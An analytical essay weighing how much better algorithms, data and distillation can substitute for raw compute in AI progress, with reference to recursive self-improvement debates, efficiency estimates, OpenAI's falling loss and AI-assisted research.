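In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with animal nervous systems and concluded that the machines of his day were far too weak for what researchers wanted to do with them. He thought this distorted the field, because researchers put their effort into clever ways around problems that faster machines would remove.

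Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a similar conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers began by building human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use ever more computation eventually did much better. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

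In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that better cognitive design can matter far more than extra hardware. He pointed out that human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but no team of four chimpanzees does any science. A program that could rewrite its own design might use each improvement to find the next, and become much more capable on the same machines. Hanson thought ability comes mostly from a great many separate pieces of knowledge and technique, which many people and organisations accumulate slowly. If so, one insight about design would rarely put a single system far ahead.

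Sutton and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Sutton objects to people building in what they have already discovered, and he wants systems that can make such discoveries themselves. Grokking is a small example: after thousands of passes through the same data, a network that had not been given trigonometry learned a circuit that adds angles. The extra computation led to the better organisation. Search and learning also depend on design, since some networks learn far more than others from the same amount of computation.

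What remains in dispute is how much computation a better design can replace, and how much computation it takes to find one.

### Measuring a gain in efficiency

If an old method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a given level of performance and a new one needs 250, algorithmic efficiency has improved fourfold. Researchers often report a *halving time*, which is how long it takes for the required compute to fall by half. If the halving time is h months, the gain over a year is a factor of

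2^(12/h).

A halving time of 12 months therefore means a factor of 2 a year, and 6 months means a factor of 4.

In an early estimate from image classification, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that by 2019, engineers could match AlexNet, a network from 2012, with 44 times less training compute. The paper explains that this figure may greatly underestimate progress, because an efficiency gain can be measured only on tasks the old method could already do. For a new ability, the old method might have needed an enormous amount of compute, or might have failed with any amount.

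For language models, researchers usually compare methods with a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and compute. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the usual form as a power law, which plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, fitted such a formula to published results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The uncertainty range is 5 to 14 months, so the compute needed may have fallen by a factor of anywhere from 5.3 to 1.8 each year.

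In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running models, not of training them. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition between companies and cheaper hardware, they attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress count whatever improvement the measured inputs can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure productivity. The unexplained improvement includes gains from better training data, which changes what a network learns from rather than how it learns.

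Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains from better data from those from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of recipes and texts, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The two gains hardly depended on each other, so together they reduced the compute needed roughly 44-fold over six years.

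| What researchers measured | Halving time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Training language models, 2012 to 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Training small language models, 2019 to 2025 | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| Using language models | 8 months | 3 times |

All of these are substantial, but Patel and Han's result suggests that much of the gain may have little to do with better internal codes. In 2019, the public text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, it came from the whole web, filtered by programs trained to select text that improves a model. People had organised the learner's experience better, and in these small models that helped more than three times as much as improving the organisation of the learner itself.

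Patel and Han think this would be a misleading way to judge work on models. Larger models tend to break during training, because their gradients (the signals used to adjust the weights) can explode or vanish, or the hardware can run out of memory. Much of the research on models has removed such obstacles, so better organisation has allowed developers to use more compute rather than serving as a substitute for it. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from text of mixed quality.

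### Gains that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), led by Gundlach, found that a better method doesn't benefit everyone equally, although a yearly factor implies that it does. The paper started from an earlier estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed important inventions from small models one at a time and found that those inventions explained less than a tenfold gain. Other inventions in the literature might account for another factor of ten, which would still leave over 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

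Most of the gain came from replacing recurrent networks with transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. Suppose an old and a new method do equally well with one unit of compute. As compute C increases, the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to 1/C^0.10 for the old method and 1/C^0.12 for the new one. The old method then needs C^1.2 units to match what the new one achieves with C.

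| Compute for the new method | Compute for the old method | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 10 times |
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 100 times |

Every row shows the same invention at a different computing budget. By adding scale-dependent gains like this one, the researchers could explain a 6,930-fold improvement. Developers using the most compute saw gains by a factor of tens of thousands, while developers of smaller models saw gains much closer to the improvement in hardware.

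Ho and colleagues had considered this possibility and rejected it. They tried a version of their formula in which only the exponents improved over time, and it predicted results about as well as versions with no algorithmic progress. But newer models have usually also been larger, so published results make it hard to distinguish gains that come with time from gains that come with scale. Experiments that vary the method and the compute separately are better evidence, although these particular experiments extrapolated from small models.

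*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of the same idea. The conventional formula for capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000 under either formula. Raising A to 1,000 gives 100,000 under the conventional formula, but changes nothing under the alternative, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. Raising T to 1,000 as well takes capability to a million under both.

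Nobody thinks the real relation is quite this stark, but if it is anything like this, a system that improved its algorithms on fixed hardware would soon run out of improvements it could use. That would be a serious problem for Yudkowsky's scenario.

### What small models inherit

The rapid improvement of small models seems to be evidence that better organisation can replace computing power. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by Xiao and colleagues, measures a model's *capability density*, which is the number of weights a reference model would need for the same performance, divided by the number the model has. A model with 3 billion weights that does as well as a 6-billion-weight reference model has a density of 2. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), density doubled about every 3.3 months across 29 open models, which is a factor of about 12 a year.

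However, density depends on the number of weights and doesn't account for how much training they received. A developer can make a small model denser by training it for longer, which uses more compute up front but less each time someone uses the model. Patel and Han mention that, partly for this reason, developers train leading models on up to 100 times more data than would make the best use of a training budget. So the factor of 12 isn't comparable with Ho and colleagues' 2.8.

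The doubling of density every 3.5 months also doesn't apply to everything a model knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A model with ten times as many weights scored about 15 percentage points higher. If the doubling had applied to facts, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 points a year. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, or about 1.6 a year, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

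We would expect this from the theory of compression. Someone's date of birth doesn't follow from other facts, so a model has to store it, and no rearrangement will fit thousands of unrelated dates into much less space. But a method of solving equations replaces any number of stored answers. Better organisation can replace weights where there are regularities to find, and reasoning seems to have far more of them than trivia.

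Many small models also get some of their ability from *distillation*, which means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. Ordinary text shows only the word that came next, but a teacher can give a probability for every possible word, or a worked solution where the student would otherwise have only the answer. The student gets a cleaner version of what the teacher extracted from much messier data.

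DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 compares two ways of training the same 32-billion-weight model. The model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition after training on R1's outputs, but 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning of its own. Training on R1's outputs meant the model didn't have to rediscover what R1 had learned, but it relied on the computing power already used to train R1.

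In this invented example, training a teacher takes 100 units of compute. Training each student takes 1 unit with the teacher's help and 10 without it.

| Students trained | Total with distillation | Total without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 10 |
| 11 | 111 | 110 |
| 12 | 112 | 120 |
| 100 | 200 | 1,000 |

Distillation appears to give a tenfold gain in efficiency if only the student's computing is counted. When the teacher's is included, distillation uses more computing power than it saves until there are 12 students, though developers often have other uses for the teacher.

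Microsoft AI (2026) chose not to use distillation for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, on the principle that a model should learn its capabilities rather than inherit them. It accepts that imitation is faster, but considers the result harder to steer. Distillation can pass on organisation with little computing power once a large computation has found it, so it is weak evidence that a small system could have found the same organisation alone.

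### OpenAI's falling loss

The 13 log-perplexities that OpenAI published come from models much closer to the frontier. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to them, which show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, the nonprofit evaluator that published their analysis, has since put the later rate at four to ten times the earlier one, depending on how one fits the trend.

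An acceleration is surprising under a standard scaling law, which can be written as

loss = floor + k/C^0.15.

A model's loss has a floor, the unpredictable part that no model can remove. The Chinchilla team's results imply that the loss above this floor is proportional to compute raised to the power of roughly −0.15, so each doubling of compute removes about 10% of it. Because that 10% is taken from a shrinking amount, the loss should fall more and more slowly if compute grows at a steady rate.

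The same formula converts a fall in loss into a factor of compute:

factor = ((old loss − floor) / (new loss − floor))^(1/0.15).

If a developer's models start at 0.90, a year at the slower rate takes them to 0.878, and a year at the faster rate takes them to 0.744.

| Assumed floor | Compute factor at the slower rate | Compute factor at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 7.4 |
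| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 133 |

Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, so the faster rate could be equivalent to multiplying compute by anything from about 4 to more than 100 each year. This factor also depends on the exponent. With a floor of 0.5, changing the exponent to 0.20 reduces the factor from 27 to 12, and changing the exponent to 0.10 raises the factor to 140. Comparisons between developers are therefore nearly meaningless unless they agree on a floor and an exponent for the same data.

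Even an exact factor wouldn't separate the effects of better organisation and computing power, because it combines better methods and data with any extra compute OpenAI used. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help separate them.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is about when the steep fall begins. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems with pretraining, applied the improvements that people had been saving up, and then used a backlog of compute in quick succession. gw thinks other explanations should have to beat this one.

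The timing fits gw's account, but it also fits the explanation that AI systems had started to speed up research on their own successors. We can't tell from the published losses which is right.

The measurements are also open to doubt. The possible tokenizer change that Mowshowitz mentions came with GPT-4o, long before the steep fall, so it can't have caused that fall, but it could have made the earlier trend look too flat. If the new tokenizer produced 2% fewer tokens from the same code, the loss per token would rise by about 0.019, enough to hide nearly a year's improvement at the earlier rate.

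OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little held-out code to test on. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic's loss curve, based on different data, is some evidence against an artefact. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

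Broad measures of capability show no break matching the acceleration, which is odd if the acceleration is real. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason before answering. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while hardly changing log-perplexity, and the balance between the two kinds of progress in OpenAI's models may have changed over time. METR presents this as a hypothesis in an unfinished research note. If it is right, the loss did not reflect part of the improvement before 2026, so it makes the acceleration look more sudden than it was.

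### Who does the organising

Training changes the network's weights in ways nobody specifies, and this produces the grokked circuit, the packed features and H-Net's boundaries. But these gains usually stay in one network. The next network starts from random weights and has to learn everything again, unless its developers distil the old one or continue training it. The training procedure also stays the same.

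Most of the gains in the efficiency estimates came from human engineers, who invented the transformer, fixed the failures that stopped large models from training, and chose better training text. A language model doesn't redesign its own architecture during pretraining, so a halving time of eight months mainly measures how quickly researchers improve their methods.

AI models now contribute to that work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, and builds on those that score best. It made an important operation in the training of Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Gemini models were among those proposing the changes, so the system helped make its own training more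 efficient. The gain was small, though, and it depended on people choosing the problem and supplying the automatic test.

The share of research that AI does has grown quickly since then. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also measures who led the work, and Claude's share of the resulting improvement may differ.

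Outside tests make such a role plausible. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Search like AlphaEvolve's relies on these skills.

It is harder to show that AI assistance has already accelerated progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did much the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, since agents were still poor in 2024. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If AI assistance had caused a further acceleration,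 one might expect at least one company's trend to have sped up twice.

### What it costs to find an improvement

An efficiency estimate compares the old training run with the new one and leaves out the compute used for experiments in between. Suppose a team runs 500 experiments, each using 1% of the compute of a full training run, and finds a change that reduces the compute needed for a full run by 20%. The experiments used as much compute as five full runs, so it takes 25 runs of the same size to save that much. If the next run is 100 times larger, the change saves as much compute as 20 of the original runs used, which is more than the experiments used. Growing compute budgets are therefore a large part of why searching for better methods is worthwhile.

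Public records rarely include failed attempts. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that began in May 2024, people compete to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Within a year they had cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three. That is an impressive gain from better organisation on fixed hardware, but the list of records omits the ideas that didn't work and the compute that people and AI agents used on them.

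At large companies, the search for better organisation can use more compute than the resulting models do. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to the final training of released models or to serving users. A company that cut the compute for its final runs tenfold through such experiments would have replaced some computing power with better organisation, but it would have used a lot of computing power to find that organisation.

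### Whether compute limits the search

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that a shortage of compute would make improvements harder to discover as well as harder to use. If a method's advantage appears only in large models, a small experiment may show no benefit, and the team will probably drop the idea. Adding more researchers, human or AI, wouldn't help much, because they would all be waiting for the same machines.

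One reply, raised in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is that researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because they had large budgets. Compute was growing every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well at scale. A field with fixed hardware might have found different improvements, though nobody can rerun the last fifteen years to check.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the small AI company Magic, offers some evidence for this reply. The company reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. Magic had far fewer chips than the leading companies and says efficiency was its only way to compete. When it then used ten times as much compute, its model predicted text better than every open base model. These are large gains, although the cost excludes the years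 of work before the training run. The comparison also uses perplexity, so it doesn't cover the effects of later training.

Better researchers might also need fewer experiments. An AI system that could predict which ideas would fail would get more from each unit of compute, which is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Patel and Han report a more modest suggestion from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that automated researchers could quickly improve training data by testing many versions of it. That would speed up the search by running more experiments, so it would need more compute.

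The disagreement matters for proposals to cap perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies would keep finding better algorithms while the cap was in force. A company that broke the cap, or waited for it to end, could then use all of them at once and return to something close to the original trend. Lorica reports that Anthropic has raised a similar concern. The size of that jump would depend on whether researchers can find good methods without training ever larger models. If the most valuable improvements appear only at scale, a cap would slow their discovery too, and companies would have fewer improvements to apply once they exceeded it.
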